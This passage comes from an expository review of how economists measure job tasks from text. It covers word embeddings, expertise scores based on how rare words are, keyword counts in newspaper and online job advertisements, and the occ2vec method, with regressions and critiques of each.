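If the 80th percentile is 0.80 and the highest score is 0.95, a raw score of 0.86 becomes 0.4. Rescaling helps most when a study adds up scores over many pairs, because a large number of weak similarities could otherwise outweigh the strong ones.

To check the scores against an outcome, they used data on workers' moves between occupations, which other economists had compiled from the records of Burning Glass Technologies, a labor-market data company. Workers should find it easier to move to an occupation with similar tasks. The regression was

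log(share_ij) = α + β × ρ_ij + α_i + α_j + ε_ij.

Here share_ij is the fraction of workers leaving occupation i who go to occupation j, and ρ_ij is the similarity of the two task descriptions. The terms α_i and α_j account for some occupations losing or attracting more workers overall. The table gives the share of the variation in moves that each similarity score explained across about 258,000 pairs of occupations.

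| Similarity score | Without occupation terms | With occupation terms |
|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF average of GloVe vectors | 17% | 21% |
| TF-IDF average of fastText vectors | 16% | 19% |
| TF-IDF word counts | 13% | 15% |
| Topic model | not reported | 1.9% |

A ten-percentile increase in the similarity of two occupations was associated with a share of movers about 36% larger. But word vectors beat word counts by only a few points, and counts kept some predictive power when all the scores were in the same regression, so exact word matches seem to contain some information that averaging obscures.

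The topic model was latent Dirichlet allocation, which sorts words that occur in the same documents into topics and describes each document by its mix of topics. Seegmiller and colleagues tried several numbers of topics, and even the best version, with 100 topics, did poorly. They blame the small amount of text and expect the same problem with Doc2Vec, which they didn't test. The topic model had to learn from about 700 descriptions, while the word vectors had already been trained on billions of words, so the result is better evidence about the effect of training data than about topic models in general.

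The 80th-percentile adjustment made the predictions worse here. With occupation terms, the GloVe scores explained 21% of the variation before the adjustment and 14% after it. The adjustment erases differences among the less similar pairs, which evidently matter for job changes.

Job changes are a useful test of the vectors because the vectors were built without them. But job changes also depend on pay, licensing and normal career paths, so even a perfect measure of task similarity would leave much of the variation unexplained. The regression also can't include pairs of occupations that nobody moved between, because the logarithm of zero is undefined. Those pairs are probably among the least similar.

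### Do different methods agree?

In their 2022 draft, Ash and Hansen found that different averages of word vectors agreed closely with one another but less closely with Doc2Vec and topic models. Seegmiller and colleagues conclude from the draft that the choice of embedding isn't very important in many settings.

The published version, *Text Algorithms in Economics* (Ash and Hansen, 2023), is less reassuring about how closely the methods agree. It compared ten methods on the 2019 risk disclosures of 4,033 firms: two kinds of word counts, five kinds of averaged word vectors and three ways of compressing word counts. Doc2Vec was not included. Some of the averaged vectors agreed closely with one another, but the average correlation across all ten methods was only 0.64. Two methods matched on which of two firms was more similar to a third 78% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

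To check whether the disagreements were harmless noise, Ash and Hansen then regressed each method's scores on whether two firms were in the same sector, how closely their stock returns moved together, and how much they differed in size. The coefficients differed considerably between methods, as did the characteristic most closely related to the text, so the choice of method can change a study's conclusions. For occupations, the safest reading is that switching from GloVe to fastText will probably change little, as in the test on job changes, but switching from averages to another kind of method might change a lot.

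### What an average leaves out

An average of word vectors ignores word order. "Train workers who operate machines" and "operate machines that train workers" get the same vector once stop words are removed, although the first describes a human instructor and the second automated training. Negation is often lost too, because many stop-word lists include "not". A sentence encoder can preserve word order and negation within a statement, but averaging the statements still discards other information.

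Averaging discards how varied an occupation's tasks are. In the invented example above, a worker who spends half the day reconciling and half greeting would have the average vector (2, 2), the same as a worker who only records payments. Their cosine is 1, although they have no task in common. An equal-weight average also ignores how much time each task takes, and even correct time shares wouldn't show how difficult each task is or how much training it requires.

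In his Noema essay *AI Could Actually Help Rebuild The Middle Class*, David Autor says that crossing guards and air traffic controllers do broadly the same job, since both make rapid decisions to prevent collisions. But the jobs differ in difficulty, and only controllers need years of specialized training. Median annual earnings are $36,370 for crossing guards and $137,380 for controllers, according to the lecture slides *Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2026). Cosine similarity can't capture this difference because it measures how far apart two occupations are, without showing which requires more expertise.

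### Measuring expertise by the rarity of words

In *Expertise*, Autor and Thompson (2025) developed a text measure that does have such a direction, without using embeddings. They start from the idea that people balance brevity against the risk of being misunderstood. Two economists can just say "elasticity", but with a stranger they would have to explain how one variable's percentage change affects another's. Specialists therefore develop words for things they encounter often and other people rarely do. These words are uncommon overall and occur mostly in one subject area.

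The scores come from a 1995 guide to word frequencies in some 60,000 samples of educational texts. For each word, the guide gives an index,

SFI = 10 × (log₁₀ U + 4),

where U is the word's frequency per million words, adjusted for how evenly it is spread across subjects. "Color" scores 61.0 and "luminance" 30.5, which makes "luminance" about a thousand times rarer. Subtracting the index from 100 makes higher numbers mean more expertise, so "luminance" gets 69.5 and "color" 39.0.

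Some words that are uncommon in print, such as "mop", aren't expert words. To limit errors from such words, Autor and Thompson adjusted extreme scores using a list of 3,000 words that fourth graders know. They then averaged the word scores in each task, averaged the task scores in each occupation without weights, and standardized the results across 303 occupations. On a similar scale for single tasks, guarding street crossings scores −8.13, and monitoring the arrival and departure of aircraft scores 4.15.

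The measure predicts pay fairly well. In Autor and Thompson's regressions, an occupation one standard deviation higher in expertise paid about 18% more in 1980 and 36% more in 2018. Allowing for workers' education and the broad type of occupation reduced these differences to about 7% and 13%. The measure works badly for managers, whose task statements contain vague phrases such as "improve efficiency". Among managers, occupations with higher scores tended to pay less.

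Autor and Thompson also studied what happens when an occupation loses or gains tasks. The 1977 DOT and the 2018 O*NET describe the same tasks in different words, so they matched tasks by using an OpenAI model to turn each task statement into a 1,536-entry vector. They counted two tasks as the same if their vectors were within a distance of 0.95, a cutoff they chose after checking 600 proposed matches by hand. Because the vectors have length one, this corresponds to a cosine of about 0.55. For file clerks, the method classified operating a keypunch machine as a removed task and entering data into computer systems as an added one. These could also be seen as the same task done with a newer machine, and how such cases are classified depends on the cutoff.

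Their theory predicts that losing simple tasks makes an occupation more expert, which raises its pay but reduces the number of people who can do it. Losing expert tasks should have the opposite effects. The history of two clerical occupations fits this prediction.

| Occupation | Employment, 1980 | Employment, 2018 | Real hourly wage, 1980 | Real hourly wage, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeping and accounting clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
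| Stock and inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

Across all 303 occupations, a 0.1 standard deviation rise in expertise per decade was associated with wage growth about 1.8% higher per decade and employment growth about 5% lower. The change in expertise alone explained only about 3.5% of the variation in wage growth and 2.3% in employment growth.

Any measure that only counts how many tasks a machine could do misses whether losing those tasks would raise or lower an occupation's expertise. Autor and Thompson calculated that if every routine task disappeared, accounting clerks' expertise would rise by about two standard deviations, while payroll clerks' would fall by about as much. The two occupations paid similarly in 1980, and averaged embeddings would probably place them close together.

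The expertise score is also an average and shares some of the same faults. It gives a task that takes five minutes a week as much weight as one that takes all day. In Autor and Thompson's theory, the most expert task determines who can enter an occupation, but they measure expertise as the mean over all tasks. An occupation with one very demanding task and many simple ones will look less expert than the theory implies.

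### Keeping the tasks apart

Some researchers avoid compressing an occupation into one vector. Xu, Loaiza and Uribe built an "occupational translator" that matches occupations between different versions of a classification, described in *Enabling Workforce Intelligence through Occupational Taxonomy Alignment* (2026). They used a sentence encoder to turn about 17,000 task statements into vectors, then sorted the statements into 750 clusters of similar tasks. They represented each occupation as a small network of these clusters, with stronger links between clusters that often occur in the same occupations.

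To compare two occupations, the program pairs up their clusters so that the total mismatch is as small as possible, and that total is the distance between the occupations. Two clusters match well if they have similar meanings and similar links to the rest of their occupations. With this method, the worker who reconciles and greets would no longer look identical to the one who records payments, because neither of the first worker's tasks has a close match. Unlike a single cosine, the pairing also shows which tasks correspond.

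Xu and colleagues tested the translator by matching the O*NET occupations of 2017 with those of 2024. For 776 of the 959 older occupations (81%), the closest match agreed with the official conversion table, and for 93% the official match was among the five closest. Agreement was lowest for construction and extraction occupations. It was also low for education and library occupations, possibly because they have only about 9 tasks on average, compared with about 20 elsewhere. Many task statements probably stayed the same between the two versions, which would make the test easier. Xu and colleagues also didn't compare the translator with a plain average of task vectors, so it's unclear from this test how much the network adds. Because every cluster in an occupation has equal weight, the translator still doesn't account for how workers divide their time.

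## What do job advertisements show that task surveys miss?

Most of the vectors described so far came from the task statements in O*NET, which is updated slowly and has only one profile per occupation. But employers write job advertisements every day, each for a particular job at a particular firm, and newspaper archives hold advertisements from decades before O*NET began. Researchers use these advertisements to study how the tasks in an occupation change over time and differ between employers.

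### Counting keywords

The simplest way to measure tasks in job advertisements is to choose words for each kind of task and count how often they occur. One set of words came from the questions in a survey that asked West German workers about their activities. In a 2006 study, Alexandra Spitz-Oener used four waves of this survey and sorted the activities into five categories like those of Autor, Levy and Murnane. Later researchers searched advertisements for the names of those activities. In a 2018 study of online advertisements, David Deming and Lisa Kahn drew up a similar set of words for skills.

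| Origin | Category | Some of the words |
|---|---|---|
| Spitz-Oener | Nonroutine analytic | analyze, design, evaluate, plan, research |
| Spitz-Oener | Nonroutine interactive | advise, coordinate, negotiate, sell, teaching |
| Spitz-Oener | Nonroutine manual | repair, renovate, restore, serving |
| Spitz-Oener | Routine cognitive | bookkeeping, calculate, correcting, measuring |
| Spitz-Oener | Routine manual | control, equip, equipment, operate |
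| Deming and Kahn | Cognitive | problem solving, critical thinking, math |
| Deming and Kahn | Social | communication, teamwork, negotiation |
| Deming and Kahn | Financial | accounting, budgeting, cost |

Deming and Kahn found that firms whose advertisements often mention social and cognitive skills have higher labor productivity and pay higher wages. O*NET data can't reveal this pattern because its profiles don't distinguish between firms.

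Guy Michaels, Ferdinand Rauch and Stephen Redding applied a related method to survey text in 2019. They took the verbs from the DOT's descriptions of occupations and used a thesaurus to work out what kinds of activity they described. Verbs suit this because a task is something a worker does, while a noun like "equipment" could appear in almost any advertisement. In the newspaper data described below, mechanical engineers and design engineers rank among the top five job titles for routine manual words, alongside machinists, probably because engineers design equipment and controls, and a keyword count can't distinguish designing a machine from operating one.

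Keyword counts have a more serious problem when the advertisements span decades, because employers change their wording. "Creative" and "innovative" describe much the same ability, but the use of "innovative" grew faster during the second half of the twentieth century. Suppose advertisements in one decade contain "creative" three times per 1,000 words and never contain "innovative", and decades later they contain "creative" once and "innovative" twice. The combined count is unchanged, but a researcher who counts only "creative" will conclude that demand for the skill fell by two thirds, and one who counts only "innovative" will conclude that it rose from zero.

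### Extending the word lists with word vectors

Atalay, Phongthiengtham and colleagues (2019), in *The Evolution of Work in the United States*, used word vectors to find such synonyms automatically. They bought the scanned text of the *New York Times* from 1940 to 2000, the *Wall Street Journal* from 1940 to 1998 and the *Boston Globe* from 1960 to 1983. A topic model picked out the pages with job advertisements. Another program then looked for where each advertisement began and ended, using signs such as a job title in capitals, an employer's address or the phrase "equal opportunity". This produced 8.3 million advertisements, and the researchers could assign occupation codes to 7.8 million.

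They trained a CBOW model, which learns a word's vector by predicting the word from its neighbors, on the newspaper text and two months of online advertisements. For each word in Spitz-Oener's categories, they added the words with the most similar vectors. Synonyms such as "creative" and "innovative" have similar vectors. So do some incorrectly scanned words and their correct forms, such as "adverhslng" and "advertising", so the method also corrects for some scanning errors.

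Atalay and colleagues illustrate the method with a page from the *New York Times* of April 10, 1960, which includes an advertisement for a transportation advertising supervisor. The program counts three nonroutine interactive words in the advertisement ("advertising", "media" and "sales") and one nonroutine analytic word ("creating"). Only "advertising" was on the original list. The model added the other three because their vectors are close to those of listed words ("media" is close to "advertising", "sales" to "selling", and "creating" to "designing"). The added words capture relevant information here, but "media" isn't a task, and "sales" would also count in an advertisement for a typist in the sales department.

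The same page shows errors at earlier steps. The program attached part of an advertisement for a methods engineer to the advertisement before it. It also classified the advertising supervisor as a supervisor of transportation workers, although the job arguably belongs with advertising.

The occupation codes came from the same CBOW model. For each newspaper job title, the program found the most similar title in O*NET's lists and copied its code. "Rn coordinator", for instance, was closest to "registered nurse supervisor", which has the code for registered nurses, 29-1141. The researchers tested this step on recent online advertisements that a commercial data company had already coded. The two sets of codes agreed to four digits 53% of the time and to six digits 36% of the time. With 840 six-digit codes to choose from, 36% is far better than guessing, and the company's codes may contain errors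 too. Nobody has a similar check for the older advertisements.

### How well the counts agree with O*NET and the DOT

To compare newspaper job advertisements with O*NET, Atalay and colleagues counted words related to each of 125 O*NET items and correlated the counts with O*NET's importance ratings across occupations. Most of the correlations were between 0.40 and 0.65. The average correlation was 0.57 for knowledge, 0.54 for skills, 0.49 for work activities and 0.32 for work styles, such as cooperation.

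A correlation of 0.5 means that either measure accounts for only a quarter of the variation in the other. Some of the disagreement probably reflects real change in the jobs, since the O*NET ratings date from decades after many of the advertisements. Some also arises because employers rarely pay for newspaper space to state obvious requirements. O*NET rates the importance of active listening at 4.5 out of 5 for lawyers and judges, but related words occurred only 0.15 times per 1,000 words in advertisements for those jobs.

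The comparison with the DOT covers both levels and changes. The table uses the five DOT variables that Autor, Levy and Murnane chose. Its last column gives the correlation between the DOT's 1977 and 1991 scores.

| Task category | DOT variable | Newspapers and DOT, 1977 levels | Newspapers and DOT, changes 1977–1991 | DOT 1977 and DOT 1991 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonroutine analytic | Mathematics | 0.79 | 0.09 | 0.98 |
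| Nonroutine interactive | Direction, control and planning | 0.16 | −0.16 | 0.93 |
| Nonroutine manual | Eye-hand-foot coordination | 0.39 | −0.11 | 0.95 |
| Routine cognitive | Set limits, tolerances or standards | 0.34 | −0.04 | 0.87 |
| Routine manual | Finger dexterity | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.95 |

The DOT and newspaper job ads agree closely about which occupations are analytic, such as engineering and computer work, but they don't agree at all about routine manual tasks. Either measure could be inaccurate, because the DOT's finger dexterity variable is only a loose stand-in for routine work, and the newspaper word list includes vague words like "control" and "equipment". The correlation for interactive tasks is low, perhaps because the DOT variable measures directing other people's work, while the newspaper list also includes selling, advertising and entertaining.

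The changes in the two sources are essentially unrelated. The last column suggests that the problem is in the DOT. Its mathematics scores correlate at 0.98 after 14 years, which suggests that examiners left the scores of many occupations unchanged. If most scores didn't change, the few differences between editions are largely noise, and even a perfect measure of changing tasks would not correlate with them. The near-zero correlations therefore don't confirm that the newspaper data are accurate.

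The surveys Spitz-Oener used, which asked German workers about their own activities in each wave, provide better support for the findings from newspaper job advertisements. She found that nearly all the change in West German task content between 1979 and 1999 took place within occupations. The DOT's two editions, by contrast, imply that American occupations became less analytic and more manual as personal computers spread.

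### How much of the change took place within occupations?

The average task content of all jobs can change in two ways. Workers can move to occupations with different tasks, or the tasks within each occupation can change. Atalay and colleagues separate the two with the formula

T_t − T_1950 = Σ_j θ_j,1950 × (T_j,t − T_j,1950) + Σ_j (θ_j,t − θ_j,1950) × T_j,t.

T_j,t is how often words for a task occur per 1,000 words in advertisements for occupation j in year t, and θ_j,t is the occupation's share of employment, from the census. T_t is the average over all occupations. The first sum gives the change within occupations, and the second gives the change caused by employment shifts between them.

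Suppose that half of all workers in 1950 are typists, whose job ads contain one analytic word per 1,000, and half are engineers, whose ads contain seven. The average is 4. By 2000, the ads for typists contain three analytic words per 1,000 and those for engineers contain nine. Engineers now make up 60% of workers, so the average is 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 9 = 6.6. The within part of the increase is 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 2 = 2.0, and the between part is −0.1 × 3 + 0.1 × 9 = 0.6. About 77% of the total increase of 2.6 therefore occurred within occupations.

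A researcher with a single survey has only one score per occupation and must use it for every year. T_j,t then equals T_j,1950, so the first sum is zero however much the work itself changed. In the example, that researcher would find a rise of 0.6 and miss the rest. This applies to every index that combines one release of O*NET with changing employment figures, and to embeddings of the task statements in one release.

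The newspaper results for 1950 to 2000 are as follows.

| Task category | Mentions per 1,000 words, 1950 | Mentions per 1,000 words, 2000 | Share of change within six-digit occupations | Share of change within job titles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonroutine analytic | 2.77 | 5.88 | 87% | 83% |
| Nonroutine interactive | 5.06 | 7.39 | 74% | 84% |
| Nonroutine manual | 0.91 | 0.75 | 103% | 88% |
| Routine cognitive | 1.89 | 0.85 | 102% | 86% |
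| Routine manual | 0.97 | 0.06 | 85% | 91% |

The share of a change that occurs within occupations can exceed 100% when employment shifts between occupations work against the overall trend. Across the five categories together, 88% of the change took place within occupations, whether an occupation means a six-digit code or a single job title.

The claim grew stronger between the draft and the journal version. The draft, *The evolving U.S. occupational structure* (Atalay, Phongthiengtham and colleagues, 2017), said only that within-occupation shifts were "at least as important" as employment shifts in the decline of routine tasks from 1960 to 2000. The abstract of the journal version, *The Evolution of Work in the United States* (Atalay, Phongthiengtham and colleagues, 2020), attributes "a substantial fraction" of the changes to narrowly defined job titles. The 88% figure remains in the article's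 text, and Saenz (2021) quotes it in *Work has transformed in the United States*, a summary for the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

The researchers calculate that figure by adding up the absolute changes in logarithms across the task categories, so a category that falls nearly to zero counts heavily. Routine manual tasks, for which the newspapers and the DOT differ most, account for more than half of the total. But leaving them out raises the share within six-digit occupations to about 92%, so the result doesn't depend on them. The pattern also varies by decade. In the 1950s, all of the rise in nonroutine analytic words came from shifts between job titles.

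The changes are easier to judge within individual job titles. Computer-controlled machine tools hardly appear in advertisements for machinists before 1980. Between the 1980s and the 1990s, as the tools spread, words for routine manual tasks in those advertisements fell from 5.5 to 3.4 per 1,000 words, and words for analytic tasks rose from 3.8 to 6.6. In advertisements for cashiers, words for routine cognitive tasks fell from 4.3 per 1,000 in the 1950s to 1.4 in the 1990s, and shops adopted bar-code scanners during that period. Case studies of both jobs had already described similar changes.

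Advertisements for real estate sales changed little, with 11.2 interactive words per 1,000 in the 1950s and 11.1 in the 1990s. If a general fashion for words about dealing with people explained the other trends, it should have affected these advertisements too. But this is only one job title, and the researchers chose it as an example of stability.

New job titles also appeared inside old occupation codes. Nearly 40% of the titles that were the most common in their six-digit code in the 1950s had disappeared by the 1990s. For example, teletype operators and data processing workers share a code, but the teletype title disappeared as the data processing title spread. Ads for newer titles tend to contain more words about analytic and interactive tasks and fewer about routine ones.

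### Are advertisements a fair record of work?

Newspaper advertisements over-represent sales, engineering and health jobs and under-represent production, transportation and repair jobs. Across broad occupational groups, the correlation between the share of advertisements and the share of employment ranged from 0.59 in 1950 to 0.81 in 1990. Atalay and colleagues weight each occupation by its employment in the census, which corrects the mix of occupations but can't show whether the machinist jobs that firms advertised were like the ones they filled by word of mouth.

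The newspapers also come from only two metropolitan areas. To see whether this matters, the researchers used 7.6 million online advertisements from the 2010s to compare Boston and New York with the rest of the country. The differences in task words were at most about 0.05 standard deviations, and smaller still within the same job title. These results are reassuring for the 2010s, but they provide little evidence about whether the two cities differed from the rest of the country in 1950.

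Another objection is that advertisements describe new jobs, while most people work in existing ones. Atalay and colleagues answered it by estimating how the stock of jobs would change as new ones gradually replaced old ones. More than four fifths of the change still occurred within job titles.

Another objection is that employers describe the worker they want, and may flatter the job, instead of recording what the worker will do. One reply is that people who answer surveys can be inaccurate too, and that constant exaggeration wouldn't affect a trend. Both points are true, but they don't settle the objection, because employers' habits can change. In advertisements for managers, words about establishing relationships rose from 0.27 to 3.01 per 1,000 between the early 1950s and the late 1990s. Managers may have done much more of this, or employers may have started to mention something managers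 had always done.

The same doubt applies to routine manual words. By 2000 their frequency had fallen by 94%, to about one mention in every 220 advertisements of average length. Yet in the online advertisements of the 2010s they occurred 0.25 times per 1,000 words, about four times as often as in newspapers around 2000. The two figures use different weights, so they aren't strictly comparable. But few people would expect routine manual work to have quadrupled, so some of the earlier fall may reflect what employers chose to put in a newspaper.

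CBOW can also add false synonyms, as Atalay and colleagues acknowledge. When they repeated the analysis with only the original words, the share of change within job titles rose from 88% to 96%, so the added words don't create the result. Errors in the occupation codes could inflate it, because mixing up occupations makes their averages more alike. The calculation by job title mostly avoids this problem and also gives 88%.

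Across the five task categories, the employment shifts measured from newspaper job ads have a correlation of 0.55 with those that Autor, Levy and Murnane found using the DOT, which is weak evidence because it rests on only five data points. Routine cognitive tasks rose by 7.5 percentiles from 1960 to 2000 in the newspaper data but fell by 5.6 from 1960 to 1998 in the DOT data. The evidence that tasks changed within occupations is fairly strong, but the size of the change in any one kind of task is much less certain.

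### Matching 155 million advertisements to O*NET tasks

Newer tools match whole sentences instead of counting words. For _Extracting O*NET Features from the NLx Corpus_, Meisenbacher, Nestorov and Norlander (2025) built a free set of programs, the Job Ad Analysis Toolkit, and ran it on more than 155 million online advertisements from 2015 to 2025. The advertisements came from the National Labor Exchange, a partnership between an employers' association and state workforce agencies.

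The toolkit first uses a small language model to identify sentences that describe tasks. For each one, a sentence encoder then finds the closest of O*NET's roughly 20,000 task statements, and the toolkit keeps the match only if the cosine similarity is at least 0.90. A similar program matches skills to ESCO, the European classification, with a cutoff of 0.87.

| Program | Precision | Recall | F1 |
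|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks (O*NET) | 0.85 | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| Skills (ESCO) | 0.86 | 0.58 | 0.70 |

Precision is the share of returned matches that are correct, recall is the share of true matches that the program finds, and F1 combines the two. About 85% of the task program's matches are correct, but it misses 44% of the true ones. The developers set high cutoffs because they preferred missed tasks to false ones. Missed tasks have little effect on a trend if the program misses them at a constant rate, but they distort it if employers' wording becomes more or less like O*NET's.

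The accuracy estimates depend on who is judging. The model that detects task sentences had an F1 of 0.994 on test sentences from the same collection as its training data, but only 0.78 to 0.81 on 20,000 other sentences, measured against the judgments of three general language models. Human coders also disagreed about which matches were correct. Among skill matches with a similarity of 0.87, one coder accepted 87% and another 56%.

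Assigning occupation codes from job titles remains difficult. Meisenbacher and colleagues tested their program on 2.86 million applications for foreign workers, in which employers reported both a job title and an occupation code. The program matched the employer's code 62% of the time at four digits and 47% at six. These rates are higher than those for the newspaper study's CBOW method, but the two methods were tested on different data. No program that reads only titles could get every code right, because O*NET lists "data analyst" under nine occupations.

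Advertisements and surveys can describe the same occupation very differently, as the results for firefighters show. The toolkit found 294,651 task mentions in 26,987 advertisements. The most common were taking part in firefighting, driving and operating fire vehicles, and conducting wildland fire training. O*NET's highest-rated tasks include rescuing survivors, putting on protective clothing and creating openings in buildings for ventilation. Only one statement, about driving and operating fire vehicles, is in the top 15 of both lists. The survey measures how important workers consider each task, while the advertisements show what employers think applicants need to know, and most applicants already know that firefighters wear protective clothing.

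The advertisement list also wrongly includes "Interview and hire applicants", in tenth place, almost certainly because the advertisements describe how the fire department will interview the applicant. Meisenbacher and colleagues noticed the same error in many occupations and left it in the data, with a warning to users. Even with more accurate matching, the toolkit could only return tasks that O*NET already lists, so it would miss work that is new to the economy or put it under an older description.

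The toolkit adds information about when the tasks in advertisements change. Among the ten most common tasks for software developers, "assign duties or responsibilities to project personnel" was absent in 2015 and made up 43.8% of mentions by 2025. Software firms may have reorganized their work around projects, or a stock phrase may have spread through their advertisements. The counts don't show which explanation is right.

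Language models may make this problem worse. Advertisements became easier to read in the months after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and Meisenbacher and colleagues suggest that recruiters had begun writing them with language models. If so, the wording of millions of advertisements changed at about the same time for reasons unrelated to the jobs. Sentence encoders handle synonyms well, but they can't distinguish new duties from ones that a chatbot made up when writing the advertisement.

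### Danish firms before and after they automated

Advertisements that reveal changes within occupations should also help show whether automation causes those changes. In *Automation and the Changing Composition of Skill Demand*, Hellsten, Pulito and Schroeder (2026) linked Danish job advertisements to firms' accounts. They counted a firm's largest yearly investment in machinery as an automation event if it was more than four times the firm's average and above 15,000 euros. Import records suggest that these investments were mainly in autonomous machines. The 4,982 firms with such an event posted 58,728 usable advertisements from 2010 to 2021.

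A language model extracted about 20 phrases about skill requirements from each advertisement. A multilingual sentence encoder compared these Danish phrases with English keyword lists derived from Deming and Kahn's. The program assigned a phrase to a skill category based on its average similarity to the five closest keywords. The encoder made the same kind of mistake as CBOW, for instance by treating "colleagues" as a social skill. The researchers reviewed the most frequent matches by hand and put the wrong ones on an exclusion list. A phrase no longer counted if it was closer to that list than to the skill's keywords.

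Hellsten and colleagues compared advertisements from the three years before an automation event with those from the three years after it. Changes within occupations accounted for 14% to 39% of the total adjustment in skill demand, depending on the skill and the group of occupations. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 88% in the American newspapers, because the two studies calculate the share differently. Hellsten and colleagues split the change into three parts (within occupations, between occupations and an interaction of the two) and divide the within part by the sum of all three, ignoring minus signs. If the parts were +2, +2 and −3, the within share would be 2/7, or 29%. The newspaper study divides by the net change, which here is 1, so its formula would give 200%. It also covers half a century, which gives jobs more time to change than the few years around an automation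 event.

Hellsten and colleagues estimated the effect of automation itself by comparing firms that had automated with firms that would do so later. Among managers and professionals, automation raised the share of soft skills, such as social and management skills, by about 8 percentage points. This estimate includes both changes within detailed occupations and shifts among them. The skills in advertisements for production and elementary workers did not change significantly.

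The result for production workers is less certain than it looks. Managers and professionals account for 60% of the advertisements but 50% of hires, and firms post about half as many advertisements per hire for production workers. The keyword lists also suit professional jobs better and may miss skills such as operating and supervising machinery. Employment records show that the automating firms did adjust. Their total employment fell by about 8%, mainly because they hired less, and production workers took about five more retraining courses per 100 workers. Job advertisements would not record this training, because it went to people the firms already employed.

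## How closely do text-based scores match survey ratings?

Measures from newspaper advertisements agree only moderately with O*NET, partly because employers leave out obvious requirements. A more direct test is to compute scores from O*NET's own text and compare them with O*NET's ratings of the same occupations. Mühlbach (2022) did this in *occ2vec* for 873 occupations and 244 attributes, which are items that O*NET rates for every occupation, such as critical thinking or static strength.

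Occ2vec is meant to score occupations on any characteristic someone can define in words, including ones O*NET doesn't rate, such as how "green" a job is. Mühlbach objects that economists who build such indexes by hand can choose the O*NET items that support their argument, and that nobody can check a new index.

### How occ2vec scores an occupation

Occ2vec starts from 17,921 pieces of O*NET text: 873 occupation descriptions, 16,804 task statements and the definitions of the 244 attributes. (Mühlbach gives the total as 17,048, which leaves out the descriptions.) A sentence encoder related to Sentence-BERT turns each piece into a vector with 1,024 entries. The occupation vectors are then

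X = WD.

D has one row for each piece of text, and W has one row for each occupation. Each row of W contains the weight of every piece of text in that occupation. Multiplying W by D gives X, which has one row of 1,024 numbers for each occupation. This is the weighted average described earlier, calculated for all occupations at once.

The weights come from O*NET's ratings, converted to a scale from 0 to 1. Astronomers score 0.74 on oral comprehension and 0.25 on depth perception, so the definition of oral comprehension counts about three times as much in their vector. Mühlbach then rescales the weights so that each of ten categories of O*NET information contributes a tenth of the vector. Two of the categories are tasks and the occupation's description, and the other eight, such as abilities, skills and work context, consist of attributes.

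Attribute definitions therefore make up 80% of every occ2vec vector. Their wording is the same for all occupations, so this part of the vector differs between occupations only because O*NET's ratings differ. Two occupations with identical task lists would still get different vectors if their O*NET ratings differed. Although occ2vec is text-based, most of its information about an occupation comes from the survey.

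To score occupations on a new characteristic, the program converts a written definition of it into a vector and calculates the cosine similarity between that vector and each occupation's. For green jobs, this could be the Bureau of Labor Statistics definition, which mentions businesses that "benefit the environment or conserve natural resources".

### Tuning the vectors

A general-purpose encoder wasn't trained to make cosine similarities match O*NET's scales. Mühlbach therefore adjusts the occupation vectors with a matrix R, chosen to minimize

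‖Y − XRA′‖².

Y contains O*NET's scores and A contains the attributes' vectors, so the expression adds up the squared differences between the actual and predicted scores. R is a 1,024 × 1,024 matrix.

To test the tuning, he randomly split the attributes into three groups. He built the occupation vectors from the tasks, the descriptions and one group of attributes, fitted R to the scores of another group, and measured the error on the third. The table gives average errors over five random splits, relative to the error without tuning.

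| Version of R | Numbers to estimate | Error on the scores used for fitting | Error on new attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tuning | 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Unrestricted | 1,048,576 | 0.000 | 1.006 |
| Diagonal | 1,024 | 0.580 | 0.964 |
| Diagonal, no negative entries | 1,024 | 0.680 | 0.842 |

The unrestricted version has more than a million numbers to adjust and only about 71,000 scores to fit (873 occupations times 81 attributes). It can reproduce every score exactly, including patterns peculiar to those 81 attributes, but because it overfits, what it learns doesn't help with new attributes. A diagonal R with no negative numbers can only stretch or shrink each of the vector's 1,024 entries, not reverse its sign. That version fits the known scores less well but reduces the error on new attributes by about 16%, so Mühlbach used it for the rest of his analysis.

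### How well the scores agree with O*NET

Mühlbach then used the tuned vectors to estimate every attribute of every occupation, 213,012 pairs in all. He calculated two kinds of rank correlation with O*NET's scores. The correlation across occupations takes one attribute at a time and measures whether occ2vec ranks the occupations as O*NET does, for example by placing judges above carpenters on critical thinking. The correlation within occupations takes one occupation at a time and measures whether occ2vec ranks its attributes as O*NET does.

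He reports correlations of 0.53 across occupations and 0.77 within them. These are the lowest values his significance tests could not reject. The test statistics imply averages of about 0.56 and 0.77, and a standard deviation of about 0.23 among the 244 correlations across occupations, so the method works much better for some attributes than for others.

The higher figure is less impressive because some attributes score high in almost every job and others in almost none. Most workers need to understand speech, for example, while few need explosive strength. A program that gave every occupation the same average profile would rank these two attributes correctly for nearly every job, but it couldn't distinguish a judge from a carpenter. Economists mostly want to rank occupations, so the correlation of 0.56 matters more to them.

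The same problem affects Mühlbach's finding that occ2vec explains 59% of the variation in O*NET's scores. That regression pools all 213,012 pairs, so much of the variation is between attributes that are high everywhere and attributes that are low everywhere. When he also allowed for each attribute's average, the explained share rose to 72%. He doesn't report how much the averages explain without occ2vec, but his results allow a rough estimate. A correlation of 0.56 means that occ2vec accounts for about 31% of the variation within an attribute. If the averages explain a share a of the total, then

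a + 0.31 × (1 − a) = 0.72,

which makes a about 0.6. Predicting each attribute's average for every occupation, with no information about the occupation at all, would thus have explained about as much as occ2vec did.

### Were the answers already in the vectors?

In the tuning test, Mühlbach kept the attributes he was predicting out of the occupation vectors. He describes no such step for the comparison of 213,012 pairs, so those vectors probably included the ratings they were supposed to predict. Before tuning, the dot product of occupation i's vector and attribute k's vector is proportional to

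w_ik + Σ_j≠k w_ij × (d_j · d_k),

where w_ij is the weight of text j in the occupation and d_j is that text's vector, with length one. The term w_ik is O*NET's rating of the very attribute being predicted, apart from the rescaling.

This direct leak is probably small, because the average attribute has a weight of only 0.8/244, or about 0.003. The weighted sum as a whole is a bigger concern, because an estimate of static strength also draws on the same analysts' ratings of dynamic strength and stamina, which have similar definitions. Leaving out one attribute at a time wouldn't solve this. A clean test would use only the task statements and descriptions.

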